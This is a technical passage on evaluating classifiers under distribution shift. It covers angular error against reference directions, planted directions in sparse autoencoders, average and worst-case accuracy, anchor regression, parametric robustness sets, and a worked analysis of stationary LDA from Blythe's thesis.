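With σ = 1, a classifier with no angular error still gets 25% of labels wrong. An angular error of 20° raises this to 26.9%, an increase of 1.9 percentage points. Without noise, the same angle would increase the error rate by 11.1 points. So in noisy problems, a clear difference in angle may barely change accuracy.

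### What counts as a small angle

Interpreting an angular error requires a baseline, which here is the angle between two random directions. *Phase transition in noisy high-dimensional random geometric graphs* (2021) shows that in d dimensions this angle θ has a density proportional to sinᵈ⁻²θ. The table is computed from that formula, with any angle θ above 90° replaced by 180° − θ, as in the definition of angular error.

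| Dimensions | Mean angle to a random direction | Chance of landing within 20° |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45.0° | 22% |
| 3 | 57.3° | 6% |
| 6 | 69.3° | 0.2% |
| 100 | 85.4° | practically zero |
| 4,096 | 89.3° | practically zero |

An error of 20° is unremarkable in two dimensions but excellent in six, the number of dimensions in Blythe's larger simulation. A's error of 59.0° is larger than the average for a random direction in two dimensions, and a random direction would have a smaller error than B 44% of the time. Yet A and B both classify the training distribution far better than chance. Their angular errors are large because they use a feature that the chosen reference direction excludes.

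In spaces with thousands of dimensions, an angle of 89° is expected between two unrelated directions, while 70° would be strong evidence of a connection. Searching many candidates for the best match lowers this baseline, because the smallest of many random angles is well below the average. *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013) derives the distribution of these extreme angles.

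### Choosing the true direction

Someone has to decide which direction is true, and this decision can settle the ranking as surely as the choice of test shift. The worked example has at least three candidates:

| Direction declared true | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stable feature alone | 59.0° | 39.8° | 0° |
| The best direction for the training distribution | 0° | 19.2° | 59.0° |
| The best direction when offsets vary between sessions with variance 1 | 19.2° | 0° | 39.8° |

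Each classifier wins one comparison. If we call the stable feature true, we decide in advance that a classifier should discard all unstable information, however useful. When the drift is known to be mild, that penalises a classifier for using good evidence.

The reference direction can be wrong even when it uses only stable information. Blythe's six-source simulation has one drifting source and five stable ones. The class means differ by 1.2 on one stable source and by 0.2 on each of the other four. Blythe measures angles from the direction of the stable source with the 1.2 difference. But the most accurate classifier that uses only stable sources would weight all five in proportion to their differences in class means, which puts it 18.4° from the reference. Its accuracy is 73.6%, compared with 72.6% for a classifier that points exactly along the reference. An angle of up to about 18° may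 therefore not be an error, depending on the direction in which the classifier deviates from the reference.

In general, accuracy under shift depends on which way a classifier leans from the known direction, as well as on how far. Suppose the worked example had a third feature that is pure noise and never drifts. A classifier that weights this feature 1 and the stable feature 1.2 has the same angular error as B, 39.8°. Its accuracy is 67.8% at every offset, whereas B's accuracy starts much higher and falls below 67.8% as the offset grows from 0 to 3.

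The direction of a source is also ambiguous when recordings mix several sources. Suppose one electrode records s + n and a second records only n, where s is the stable source. To read s, a classifier should subtract the second recording from the first, so its weights should be (1, −1). But a change in s affects only the first recording, so it moves the data along (1, 0). These directions are 45° apart, and either could reasonably be called "the direction of s". *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) calls the first a filter and the second a pattern. For LDA, the filter is Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₂) and the pattern is the difference of means, μ₁ − μ₂.

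A classifier's weights are a filter, so its angular error should be measured against a filter too. The pattern may be better for other purposes, and *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* argues for it when the aim is to specify a concept inside a network. Its results on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which the background usually goes with the type of bird, improved steadily as the chosen direction moved from filter to pattern. Blythe's orthogonal mixing avoids the question because it makes each source's filter and pattern coincide.

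### Recovering known weights

Researchers in invariant learning, who look for predictors that work equally well in several training environments, have used a similar test. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) describes a synthetic experiment in which some variables cause the outcome and others are only associated with it. In some versions, a matrix scrambles the two groups together. After training, the researchers undo the scrambling and report the average squared error of the weights on the causal variables. They also report the length of the weight vector on the non-causal variables, which should be zero.

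Separate squared errors for the causal and non-causal weights give more information than a single angle. Invariant causal prediction, an older method in the comparison, tended to reject most variables as causes, so its errors were small on the non-causal weights and large on the causal ones. It would have looked good on the non-causal weights alone, but so would a classifier that used no features. Squared error, unlike the angle, also depends on the length of the weight vector. Length matters in regression, where doubling the weights doubles the predictions, but not for a classifier whose threshold doubles too.

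Some methods come with a proof that they recover the causal weights exactly. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a method that selects the predictor with the lowest squared error among those whose error is the same in every environment. This predictor has exactly the causal weights if the outcome is a linear function of the observed variables plus noise, the causal predictor has equal error in every environment, and the environments differ enough for a certain system of equations to have only one solution. If the outcome is noisier in one environment than in another, for example, the second condition fails and the theorem no longer applies, even if the causal weights are identical everywhere.

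The data can also affect how well a method recovers known weights, and can favour one method over another. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) studies linear regression in which the true weights on half the features are zero. By the paper's measure, ordinary least squares learns no spurious correlation, but ridge regression, which adds a penalty on large weights, learns some. The amount depends on the covariance of the data, the true weights and the strength of the penalty.

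Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, found the opposite pattern in a small language model that had learned to predict sequences from a random process with three hidden states. Predicting well requires a running estimate of each state's probability, and the correct output for any such estimate can be calculated. The researchers fitted linear probes to read the three probabilities from the model's activations. For comparison, they found a reference plane by optimising directly for the part of the activations that, when altered, changes the model's output correctly.

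The least-squares probe read the probabilities about 40 times more accurately than the ridge probe, as measured by mean squared error. But its largest principal angle to the reference plane was 89.8°, compared with 28.9° for the ridge probe, and interventions based on it produced errors about 110 times as large. The reason lies in the formula for a probe's weight along each principal component of the activations:

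weight = covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n),

where n is the number of examples and λ is the strength of the ridge penalty, which is zero for least squares. A component with almost no variance gets an enormous weight if it has even a trace of covariance with the target. The penalty keeps the divisor from becoming tiny.

These figures also show that two probes can make similar predictions even when the plain angle between them is large. Given their angles to the reference, the two probes' planes must be at least 60° apart. Both still estimate the probabilities well, and their errors imply that their outputs differ by at most about 0.07 in root mean square, on a scale from 0 to 1. An accuracy test on the same kind of data would hardly distinguish them, but the angle does. The difference matters here because an intervention moves the activations along directions in which they normally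 barely vary.

### Planted directions in neural networks

The reference plane in that experiment is an estimate. Researchers can know the true directions exactly if they choose them and generate the data from them. Much of this work concerns sparse autoencoders, networks that represent each activation of a larger model as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) generates artificial activations from 16,384 known directions in a 768-dimensional space. It pairs each learned direction with a different known one, choosing the pairs that give the closest overall match, then averages the absolute cosines of the angles between them. A score of 1 would mean perfect recovery.

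None of the autoencoders the researchers trained recovered the directions perfectly, although the data fit the assumptions behind these methods exactly. The type that reproduced the activations most accurately was poor at recovering directions. When the strength of each planted feature varied more between examples, every autoencoder recovered the directions better but was worse at detecting whether a feature was present. The researchers suggest that strong variation makes a direction stand out, while weak instances become hard to distinguish from interference by other features. They also warn that artificial data can't reproduce everything in a real network, including properties that nobody has thought to model.

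Planted directions can be used to check other measures. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, trained 35 autoencoders on the same artificial data and tested whether common quality scores agreed with the known truth. One score, for spurious correlations, starts with a deliberately biased classifier, such as one trained on data in which every doctor is male. It measures how much of the bias disappears after removing the autoencoder features most associated with gender. When the test removed many features, the score was negatively correlated with true quality, which could be checked directly only because the directions were planted.

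The experimenter chooses how to plant the known directions, and that choice can reverse a ranking. Xiao and Wilson (2026), in *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, planted 16 directions in eight dimensions and compared autoencoders trained on two versions of the same data. One version stretched some axes up to 100 times as much as others, and the other removed the stretching, but both contained the same information. When they planted the directions before stretching, training on the unstretched version gave an average cosine of 0.836, against 0.503 for the stretched one. When they planted the directions in the stretched space, the unstretched version scored 0.482 and the stretched one 0.836. A planted-direction test can therefore be as sensitive to its design as an accuracy test is to the choice of shift.

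Researchers can also plant a known direction in a real language model. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) adds a random vector to a model's activations while it generates text, then feeds the text to an unaltered copy of the model. The copy's activations have a significant cosine similarity to the planted vector, so the vector can be identified from the text. This works partly because a random direction in a space with so many dimensions is almost at right angles to the directions the model normally uses.

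For naturally occurring concepts, such as deception, nobody knows the true direction. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) compares five estimated directions for each of three behaviours by their pairwise cosines. A cosine near 1 shows that two methods found nearly the same direction, but both could be wrong in the same way. *Probing the Probes* (2025) instead compares ordinary probes with a direction deliberately trained to detect features that are merely correlated with a concept. It found that probes often classify accurately while relying heavily on such features. Closeness to this direction is a clear warning that a probe may be wrong, but distance from it doesn't prove that the probe is right.

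### Classifiers that are not linear

A nonlinear classifier has no single direction w. Its boundary is curved, so the features that matter most may differ from one input to another. Comparing weights doesn't help much either, because two networks that differ only in the order of their hidden units compute the same function with different weights.

For some purposes a subspace is enough, and principal angles can still measure its error. *MAxBench* (2026) compares methods that locate a concept inside a network. Depending on the method, the result is a single direction, a flat subspace or a curved surface. A curved surface has no fixed angle to a reference direction.

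The other option is to compare outputs. *Generalization performance of narrow one-hidden layer networks in the teacher-student setting* (2025) analyses a network trained on labels from another network, the teacher. Let r be the correlation between the two networks' outputs before they become labels. Without label noise, the error rate is arccos(r)/π, the same form as the rule for linear classifiers, in which r is the cosine of the covariance-weighted angle. *Generalization properties of the token perceptron* (2026) extends the idea to models whose outputs are vectors, and recovers the same formula when the output is a single number.

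Even this formula may not hold for an arbitrary classifier, because it relies on the outputs being approximately Gaussian. An evaluator can still use the probability that the classifier disagrees with the true rule. Like the correlation r, that probability depends on the distribution of the inputs, so the evaluator has to choose an input distribution.

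## Average and worst-case accuracy over many shifts

An evaluator can specify a collection of shifts and score each classifier over all of them instead of picking one test shift. The evaluator can report average accuracy, which requires specifying how often each shift occurs, or worst-case accuracy, which is the classifier's lowest accuracy on any shift in the collection. Worst-case accuracy requires specifying only which shifts can occur.

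### Averaging over random offsets

Averaging needs no new method when every epoch's offset comes from the same Gaussian, and Blythe derives this as follows. Each epoch has its own mean θ, which comes from a Gaussian with mean α and variance β². Within the epoch, the data are Gaussian around θ with variance σ². An observation from a randomly chosen epoch is then

x = θ + ε,

where ε is the scatter within the epoch and is independent of θ. A sum of independent Gaussians is Gaussian, and the variances add, so the pooled data have mean α and variance σ² + β². If both classes move in this way, the pooled classes are again Gaussian with equal covariance, and LDA is already the best classifier for them. Blythe concludes that sLDA is useful only where this description of the changes fails.

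In the two-feature example, suppose that each session's offset comes from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation κ. Both classes move together, so the gap between them on the unstable feature is still 2, but the variance of that feature rises from 1 to 1 + κ². LDA on the pooled data therefore has weights proportional to

(2/(1 + κ²), 1.2).

For any classifier with direction (wₙ, wₛ) of length 1, the projected data now have variance 1 + wₙ²κ² within each class, so the average accuracy is

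Φ(m / (2√(1 + wₙ²κ²))),

where m is again the gap between the classes along the classifier's direction.

| κ | Pooled LDA weights | Angle from stable feature | A | B | C | Pooled LDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 1.2) | 59.0° | 87.8% | 86.5% | 72.6% | 87.8% |
| 0.5 | (1.6, 1.2) | 53.1° | 85.8% | 85.3% | 72.6% | 85.9% |
| 1 | (1, 1.2) | 39.8° | 81.2% | 82.3% | 72.6% | 82.3% |
| 2 | (0.4, 1.2) | 18.4° | 72.2% | 75.1% | 72.6% | 77.3% |

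As the offsets become more variable, pooled LDA relies less on the unstable feature, even though its training data don't label that feature as unstable. At κ = 2, it outperforms all three original classifiers.

The ranking of A, B and C still depends on κ. A has the highest average up to a κ of about 0.66, B from there to about 2.40, and C beyond that. The ranking also depends on the shape of the distribution. Suppose the offset is 0 in eight sessions out of nine and 3 or −3 in the other. The standard deviation is 1, as in the third row of the table, but A now averages 84.1% and B 83.5%, so their order reverses.

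### How many epochs are enough

The pooling argument holds only if there are enough epochs, and collecting more data within each epoch can't make up for having too few. Blythe's larger simulation has seven training epochs. If κ is 1, then even when the offsets of all seven epochs are known exactly, the usual estimate of their variance falls between 0.27 and 2.10 in nine cases out of ten. At these two limits, the LDA directions lie 52.6° and 28.3° from the stable feature, while the best direction lies at 39.8°. With the threshold at the true midpoint, the average accuracy of each direction is only about half a percentage point below the best.

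Comparing two classifiers can take more sessions than training one. At κ = 1, B is more accurate than A by 1.1 percentage points on average, but the standard deviation of this difference between sessions is about 2.5 points. An evaluator needs about 20 test sessions for the expected difference to be twice its standard error, however many trials each session contains.

Other problems need far more. Wang, Wu and Zhang (2024), in *Lost Domain Generalization Is a Natural Consequence of Lack of Training Domains*, study learners that train on several domains and face new ones. A domain is one of the distributions that supply the data, such as a hospital or a recording session. Let E be the number of training domains and k the number of possible inputs. They prove that, for some collection of domains, even the best learner's expected error exceeds the lowest possible error by at least

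c · min((k − 1)/(Eh), √((k − 1)/E)),

where c is a constant and h, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the domains favour one label over the other. The bound holds even with unlimited data from every domain. Halving the excess error can therefore require two to four times as many domains, depending on h. The problem resembles estimating the bias of a coin, with each domain providing one toss.

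This bound is for the hardest collection of domains, and the two-feature example is much easier. Wang and colleagues also ran an experiment with colored handwritten digits. The domains differed in the probability p that an image's color disagreed with its label. The training domains had random values of p between 0 and 1, and the test domain had p = 0.5, which made color useless. The digit's shape agreed with the label 75% of the time, so 75% was the highest accuracy possible.

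Ordinary training reached 67.0% accuracy with four domains, 72.3% with ten and 74.4% with 192. Invariant risk minimization, which is designed for several training environments, rose from 55.0% with four domains to 72.9% with 192. With few domains, color is more likely to look informative by chance. Most benchmarks have few domains; each data set in DomainBed, a widely used collection, has between three and six.

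This experiment favors pooling because the test domain lies in the middle of the training range. In the original colored-digit task, the training domains have p = 0.1 and p = 0.2 and the test domain has p = 0.9. Wang and colleagues report that the best-known methods do no better than guessing on that task, and they blame the lack of training domains. The range of p that the training domains cover also matters, because color would still look reliable after adding a thousand more domains with p between 0.1 and 0.2.

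If new domains are hard to collect, an evaluator can make them from existing data. *ControlledShifts* (2026) does this for trajectory prediction. One function describes each recorded scenario along some axis of variation, and another selects which scenarios to withhold for testing. The format and quality of the data stay the same, so each split changes only the chosen axis. Results for different axes are comparable because all the splits use the same recordings and scoring scheme. Adding an axis requires only a new pair of functions. An average over these splits would still depend on which axes the evaluator chose.

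### Worst-case accuracy

An average can hide sessions with low accuracy. At κ = 1, B's average accuracy is 82.3%, but in about one session in twenty, the offset's absolute value is above 2 and B is less than 71% accurate. Someone who must rely on the classifier in every session may care more about worst-case accuracy than the average.

In the two-feature example, accuracy falls steadily as the offset grows in either direction, so the worst-case accuracy over all offsets up to r is the accuracy at r. B has the highest worst-case accuracy when r is 1, at 81.8%, and C has the highest when r is 3, at 72.6%.

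C does best in the second comparison only because no stronger classifier was included. A classifier whose direction is 8° from the stable feature has a worst-case accuracy of 75.0% under the same limit on the offset, so it is more accurate than C at every permitted offset. Ignoring the unstable feature is best only if the offset is unlimited.

Average and worst-case accuracy can give different rankings over the same collection of shifts. If all offsets between −3 and 3 are equally likely, B averages 75.7%, C 72.6% and A 72.0%. B is the better choice for minimizing total errors over many sessions, but C is better for someone who needs an accuracy guarantee in each session.

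Other measures fall between the average and the worst case, such as the average over the worst tenth of sessions. With Gaussian offsets and κ = 1, this is about 64% for A, 70% for B and 72.6% for C, so C ranks above B, although B has the higher overall average. Giovannelli, Tan and Vicente (2026), in *Stochastic set-valued optimization and its application to robust learning*, train models on the averages of both tails of the loss, the best cases and the worst. In repeated tests on shifted data, their models' results varied less than those of ordinarily trained models, and their accuracy was competitive.

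### Anchor regression

Worst-case accuracy can also guide training. *Anchor regression* (Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2019) presents a method with a parameter that sets how large a shift to guard against. The method is for regression, predicting a number y from features x as xᵀb, so it uses mean squared error instead of accuracy.

The method needs an anchor, a variable A that records a source of variation in the training data and that the other variables do not influence. It could be the epoch, the laboratory or the batch of an experiment. Let R = y − xᵀb be the prediction error, and let P(R) be the part of it that a linear regression on the anchor can predict. If the anchor is the epoch, P(R) is simply the average error in each epoch. Anchor regression chooses b to minimise

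E[(R − P(R))²] + γ E[P(R)²].

The expectations are over the training distribution, and all variables have mean zero. A large γ penalises errors that differ systematically between epochs.

Three values of γ give older methods:

- At γ = 0, the method ignores all variation that comes with the anchor.
- At γ = 1, the two terms add up to the ordinary squared error, so the method is least squares.
- As γ grows without limit, the method approaches instrumental variables regression, which economists use to estimate causal effects.

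Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that, for any b, the penalised error above equals the largest mean squared error over a certain set of shifts. A shift v adds a fixed amount to each variable, and its effects then pass through the system to other variables. The set contains every v for which

vvᵀ ⪯ γ M E[AAᵀ] Mᵀ,

where the matrix M describes how far each variable moves with the anchor, and ⪯ means that the right side minus the left has no negative eigenvalues. If a single anchor moves a single variable, this allows shifts of up to √γ times the typical shift in training. The theorem assumes that the variables depend on one another linearly.

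An example from their paper shows why it works. The anchor A is 1 or −1 with equal probability, H is a hidden variable, and

x = A + H + noise,
y = x + 2H + noise,

where H and both noise terms are independent with variance 1. A prediction bx has the error

(1 − b)A + (3 − b)H + (1 − b)(noise in x) + (noise in y).

Only the first term depends on the anchor, so the penalised error is

(3 − b)² + (1 − b)² + 1 + γ(1 − b)².

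Now suppose that at test time x is shifted by a fixed amount t in place of A. The mean squared error is the same expression with t² in place of γ. Minimising the penalised error with γ = 5 therefore minimises the worst error over all shifts up to √5, or about 2.24. The solution is b = (4 + γ)/(2 + γ), which gives these errors:

| γ | b | No shift | t = 1 | t = 2.24 | t = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
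| 0 | 2 | 3.00 | 4.00 | 8.00 | 28.00 |
| 1 (least squares) | 1.67 | 3.22 | 3.67 | 5.44 | 14.33 |
| 5 | 1.29 | 4.02 | 4.10 | 4.43 | 6.06 |
| No limit (causal effect) | 1 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

The true causal effect of x on y is 1, and predicting with it gives the same error at every shift, much as C has the same accuracy at every offset. But for shifts below about 3.5, γ = 5 gives a lower error. Rothenhäusler and colleagues stress that predicting with the causal effect is often needlessly cautious, because real shifts are seldom unlimited.

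A guarantee against changes in one variable may also give no protection if a different variable changes. In another of their examples, the shift affects the hidden variable H instead of x. The causal effect then predicts worse than both least squares and anchor regression with γ = 5 at every size of shift they show.

Raising γ enlarges the set of shifts, but only along directions in which the training data already varied. If the training epochs drifted only in the alpha rhythm, no value of γ would protect a classifier from a loose electrode.

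### Choosing γ for real hospitals

In *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025) tried the method on 400,000 patients from nine intensive care databases in the United States, Europe and China. They mostly used the database as the anchor. They also developed a nonlinear version based on decision trees, for which the theorem does not hold. One task was to predict a patient's level of creatinine, a sign of kidney trouble, 24 hours ahead in a database that the model was not trained on.

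Choosing γ above 1 cut the nonlinear model's squared error by about 1% for four of the databases and about 3% for the most unusual one, a children's hospital. To put these seemingly small gains in context, Londschien and colleagues also measured how many patients a model trained only on the new hospital's data would need to be equally accurate. For some targets, a good choice of γ roughly doubled that number. For the children's hospital, though, fewer than 100 local patients were enough to match any of the anchor models. Collecting a little data where the model will be used may help more than guarding against unknown shifts.

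In theory, γ should be chosen according to how large the new shift will be compared with those in training. Londschien and colleagues found no good way to do this. They tried leaving out one training database at a time and picking the γ that worked best on it. This usually selected a value between 1 and 4, which suited databases like those in training but was too small for the unusual ones. Choosing γ by the worst database instead of the average did not easily solve this, because some hospitals' patients are harder to predict. The difference in error between hospitals was much larger than any gain from anchor regression, so the hospital with the largest error was not necessarily the one with the largest shift.

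Prior knowledge of the shift wasn't a reliable guide to choosing γ either, because the best γ also depended on an unrelated training setting. This number is supposed to describe the size of the shift, but making the ordinary penalty on large weights ten times as strong reduced the best γ by a factor of about ten.

### The worst subpopulation in existing data

An evaluator often has a finished model and only one data set to test it on. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, estimate worst-case performance in that situation. The user specifies:

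- immutable variables Z, whose distribution must stay the same
- mutable variables W, whose distribution may change for any given Z
- a share of the population, 1 − α.

The method finds the subpopulation of that size with the highest average loss. It can select people only by their values of W and Z, and it must select the same share of the people at each value of Z.

Suppose a diagnostic model is wrong for 4% of young patients who had a certain blood test and 8% of those who did not. Among old patients, the figures are 20% and 30%. The four groups are equally large, so the overall error is 15.5%. If testing may change but the age distribution may not, the worst half of the population consists of everyone without a test, with an error of 19%. If the age distribution may change too, the worst half consists of all the old patients, with an error of 25%. The second figure mostly reflects age,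 so it is less useful to someone who wants to know about changes in testing. Subbaswamy and colleagues saw a similar effect in a real model, where allowing all the inputs to change greatly altered the age distribution.

With many variables, the groups are too small to count in this way. The method instead uses machine learning to estimate μ(W, Z), the expected loss given both sets of variables, and η(Z), the level that μ exceeds for a share 1 − α of the people with that Z. The worst-case loss is

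E[η(Z) + max(μ(W, Z) − η(Z), 0)/(1 − α)].

The researchers fit μ and η on one part of the data, apply them to the rest, and add a correction for errors in the fit. They prove that this gives valid confidence intervals if, among other conditions, the estimates of μ and η improve quickly enough with more data.

They tested it on a model that diagnoses sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, from emergency department records. The training hospital ordered a particular laboratory test for 11% of patients, and a second hospital with similar patients ordered it for 23%. Using 10,000 patients from the first hospital, they held demographics and disease fixed and let test ordering vary. Among subpopulations making up 39% of these patients, the worst had a 23% ordering rate, the same as the second hospital's. The model's estimated accuracy on that subpopulation was about the same as its actual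 accuracy at the second hospital.

This is encouraging, but it is a single comparison, and the researchers used the second hospital's ordering rate to choose the 39%. Accuracy at an actual hospital need not be as low as in the worst case, so the close agreement is partly luck. Accuracy is also a weak measure here because only 2.1% of patients had sepsis, so a model that never diagnosed it would be 97.9% accurate.

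The method did find a difference between two models, one trained in the ordinary way and one trained in a way meant to make it insensitive to test ordering. The second model's advantage grew as the subpopulation shrank and was statistically significant when the subpopulation was a tenth of the patients or less.

Subbaswamy and colleagues point out that the method can change only how often events in the data occur, so it can't show how a model from an emergency department would perform on events that occur only in intensive care. Small subpopulations also require a lot of data, because the estimate becomes much noisier as they shrink. A smooth model of the loss may also miss rare groups with many errors, which makes the worst case look better than it is.

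### Parametric robustness sets

The share 1 − α is also hard to interpret. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022) gives an example in which half the patients are sick, and doctors test 73% of sick patients and 27% of healthy ones. Tested healthy patients and untested sick patients together make up 27% of all patients. If the share is below 27%, the worst subpopulation can therefore consist entirely of these two groups, as if doctors tested every healthy patient and no sick ones. No hospital would adopt that policy, although a share of 20% may sound moderate.

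Thams and colleagues have the user describe the change directly, by choosing which mechanism may change, such as doctors' decisions to order a test, and a formula for how it changes. A simple formula adds a number δ to the log-odds of testing. With δ = 1, the testing rates in the example rise from 27% to 50% for healthy patients and from 73% to 88% for sick ones. A separate δ for each group would allow more complicated policies. The user also sets a limit λ on the overall size of the change, and the robustness set contains every distribution within that limit.

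The next step is to find the worst distribution in the set. One could reweight the existing data to imitate each candidate, but a few examples can then receive enormous weights, and searching through all the candidates is hard. For small changes, Thams and colleagues use a quadratic approximation instead. For the simple change in testing it is

expected loss at δ ≈ L + gδ + ½hδ²,

where L is the present expected loss. The slope g is the average covariance between the loss and testing among patients who are alike in the variables that influence testing. If the model makes more mistakes on those who get a test, more testing will raise the loss. The curvature h is a similar covariance, with the squared deviation of testing from its expected value. Both come from the original data without reweighting, and a standard algorithm quickly finds the maximum even with many parameters. For a linear Gaussian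 model that corresponds to anchor regression, the approximation is exact.

In their main experiment, a network classified faces by gender. An image generator produced the faces from a list of attributes, such as baldness, glasses and lipstick, so the researchers could change how attributes occurred together and measure the true effect. They allowed 31 parameters to change, with a limit of λ = 2, and repeated the search on 100 validation sets.

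| | Quadratic approximation | Reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before the shift | 91.2% | 91.2% |
| True accuracy under the shift found | 87.4% | 88.9% |
| Accuracy the method predicted for that shift | 86.3% | 82.1% |
| Average search time | 0.01 s | 2.14 s |

The quadratic approximation found the more damaging shift in 96 of the 100 runs, and its prediction was more accurate. In one typical case, the shift raised the rate of baldness among older women from 4.7% to 10.9% and lowered the rate of lipstick among young women from 92.4% to 86.8%. None of 400 random shifts of the same size lowered accuracy as much. With λ = 8, the average drop was 23 percentage points instead of 3.8, so the limit largely determines how robust the network looks.

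The method requires data that records the relevant attributes, and it can't by itself represent a change in how faces look when those attributes stay the same, such as a change caused by a new camera. The approximation is also less reliable for large shifts. Thams and colleagues warn that the worst-case figure will be too optimistic if the chosen changes leave out an important one.

### How much shift a classifier tolerates

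Another approach is to set a minimum accuracy and calculate how large a shift would push a classifier below it. If users of the two-feature classifiers require 75% accuracy, A meets the requirement for offsets up to 1.33 and B for offsets up to 1.66, while C falls short even without an offset. If they require only 70%, the limits are 1.64 for A and 2.09 for B, and C meets the requirement at any offset. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) argues that this approach is easier to use, because engineers usually know what error they can accept but not how large a set of shifts to consider.

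Evaluators still have to decide how to measure the size of a shift. *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis* (Blanchet, Cui and colleagues, 2024) assigns one penalty to altering the data points and another to changing how common they are. A model's stability is the lowest total penalty needed to raise its loss to a chosen level. Blanchet and colleagues compared three ways of training a small network to predict income from census data. Adversarial training, which uses altered inputs, looked most stable when the penalty for altering data was low. A method that emphasises examples with high loss looked most stable when the penalty for changing frequencies was low. Both looked more stable than ordinary training, and the pattern was the same in data on health insurance and COVID-19 deaths. Which of the two robust methods looked more stable depended on the relative penalties,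 which the evaluator chooses.

### Has the choice only moved?

Blythe's objection still applies, because the tester now chooses a set of shifts instead of a test set and can still pick one that favours a preferred classifier. B has the highest worst-case accuracy when offsets are limited to 1, and C does when they are limited to 3. The shape of the set matters even more than its size. If both class means may move up to a distance r in any direction, instead of only along the unstable feature, each classifier's worst displacement is along its own direction. The classifier with the largest gap m, which is A, then does best for every r. At r = 1, worst-case accuracy is 77.5% for A, 76.1% for B and 64.5% for C. C looks robust only when we assume that its feature will not shift.

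Recent work has found the same problem with worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy over a list of named groups. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) compares training methods on photographs of celebrities. One existing method scored slightly higher than the paper's own on the original groups, but its score dropped by about 34.7% when the mix of images within the smallest group changed. The original test accounted for changes in how common each group was, but not for changes within a group.

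Stating the assumed limit on the shift lets others dispute it and change it. Someone who expects a different shift learns little from "B is 81.8% accurate on our shifted test set." Anyone with an opinion about the limit can use the statement "Among these three, B has the highest worst-case accuracy when the limit on offsets along this feature is between 0.62 and 1.87", and two evaluators who disagree about the limit can both accept it. For this reason, a curve of accuracy against the size of the shift is more informative than a single worst-case number. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) takes this approach, varying the share of people with more education in its test sets from 90% to 10%.

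Data can also help to set the limit. For instance, the EEG displacements that Shenoy and colleagues measured give a realistic range of offsets for each person. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) uses three parameters, which describe how much unobserved variables could matter, to bound a language model's worst-case performance. With a few labels from the new distribution, the user can adjust these parameters until the bound matches the model's performance on those labels. The adjusted parameters show how severe the shift has been, though a later shift could be worse.

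Once a model is in use, an evaluator may not need the worst case. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) take a shift that has already appeared in the incoming data, reproduce it in older labeled data, and test the model on the result. They distinguish real changes in the population from faults in the software that prepares the features, because either can produce the same change in the data. In experiments with simulated faults, making this distinction generally improved their estimates of current performance and of how much a repair would help.

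## Experiments with stationary linear discriminant analysis

Stationary LDA (sLDA) is a variant of LDA that penalises change between training epochs. Blythe tested it in simulations, where the correct direction was known, and on recordings from 80 users of a brain–computer interface. Accuracy on the recordings improved, but the control experiments make it doubtful that penalising change was the reason.

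### The objective

For each direction w, let F(w) be the ratio that LDA maximises, the squared gap between the class means divided by the spread within the classes. sLDA chooses the w that maximises

α √F(w) − (1 − α) Σᵢ Σⱼ Dᵢⱼ(w).

The sums run over the training epochs i and the two classes j. Dᵢⱼ(w) measures how much class j in epoch i differs from class j in the whole training set, after projection onto w. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets the trade-off, and a smaller α puts more weight on stability. At α = 1 the result is ordinary LDA, because taking a square root doesn't change which direction is best. The threshold is the same as in LDA.

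D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two Gaussians. Let v be the variance of the class along w over the whole training set. If the epoch's variance is r times as large and its mean lies a distance d from the overall mean, then

D = ½(d²/v + r − 1 − ln r).

The divergence is zero only if the epoch has the same mean and variance as the whole set. If the variances are equal but the means differ by half a standard deviation, the divergence is 0.125.

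These formulas correct two apparent misprints in the thesis. Blythe prints a plus sign before the second term, although the stated aim is to maximise the objective and penalise change. With a plus sign, sLDA would favour directions that drift. The printed divergence also gives the 1 and the logarithm twice their proper weight, so it would equal −½ for an epoch identical to the whole set and would be lowest for an epoch with twice the overall variance. The gradient printed below it weights r and ln r equally, as the standard formula does, so at least this second error may not have affected the program.

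The two-feature example shows how strongly the penalty acts. Suppose that the training offsets average zero and have standard deviation κ. For a direction of length 1 with weight wₙ on the unstable feature, the variance is 1 within each epoch and 1 + wₙ²κ² over the whole training set. When D is averaged over the epochs, the terms d²/v and r add up to 1 and cancel the −1, leaving ½ ln(1 + wₙ²κ²). With seven epochs and two classes, the total penalty is therefore

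7 ln(1 + wₙ²κ²).

Maximising the corrected objective with unlimited data in each epoch gives these angles from the stable feature:

| α | κ = 0.5 | κ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (LDA) | 53° | 40° |
| 0.9 | 47° | 24° |
| 0.5 | 18° | 5° |
| 0.1 | 2° | 1° |

At κ = 1, an α of 0.5 removes nearly all the weight from the unstable feature, although it may look like an even compromise. The penalty is a sum over epochs, so dividing the same recording into more epochs would make it even stronger.

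If future offsets vary as much as those in training, LDA on the pooled data is already the best choice. At κ = 1, it averages 82.3% accuracy, compared with 75.3% for sLDA with α = 0.5. In a single session, sLDA is more accurate only if the offset exceeds about 1.6. sLDA can therefore help when later drift is larger than expected from the training data, provided the drift affects the same directions.

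### Angles in simulated data

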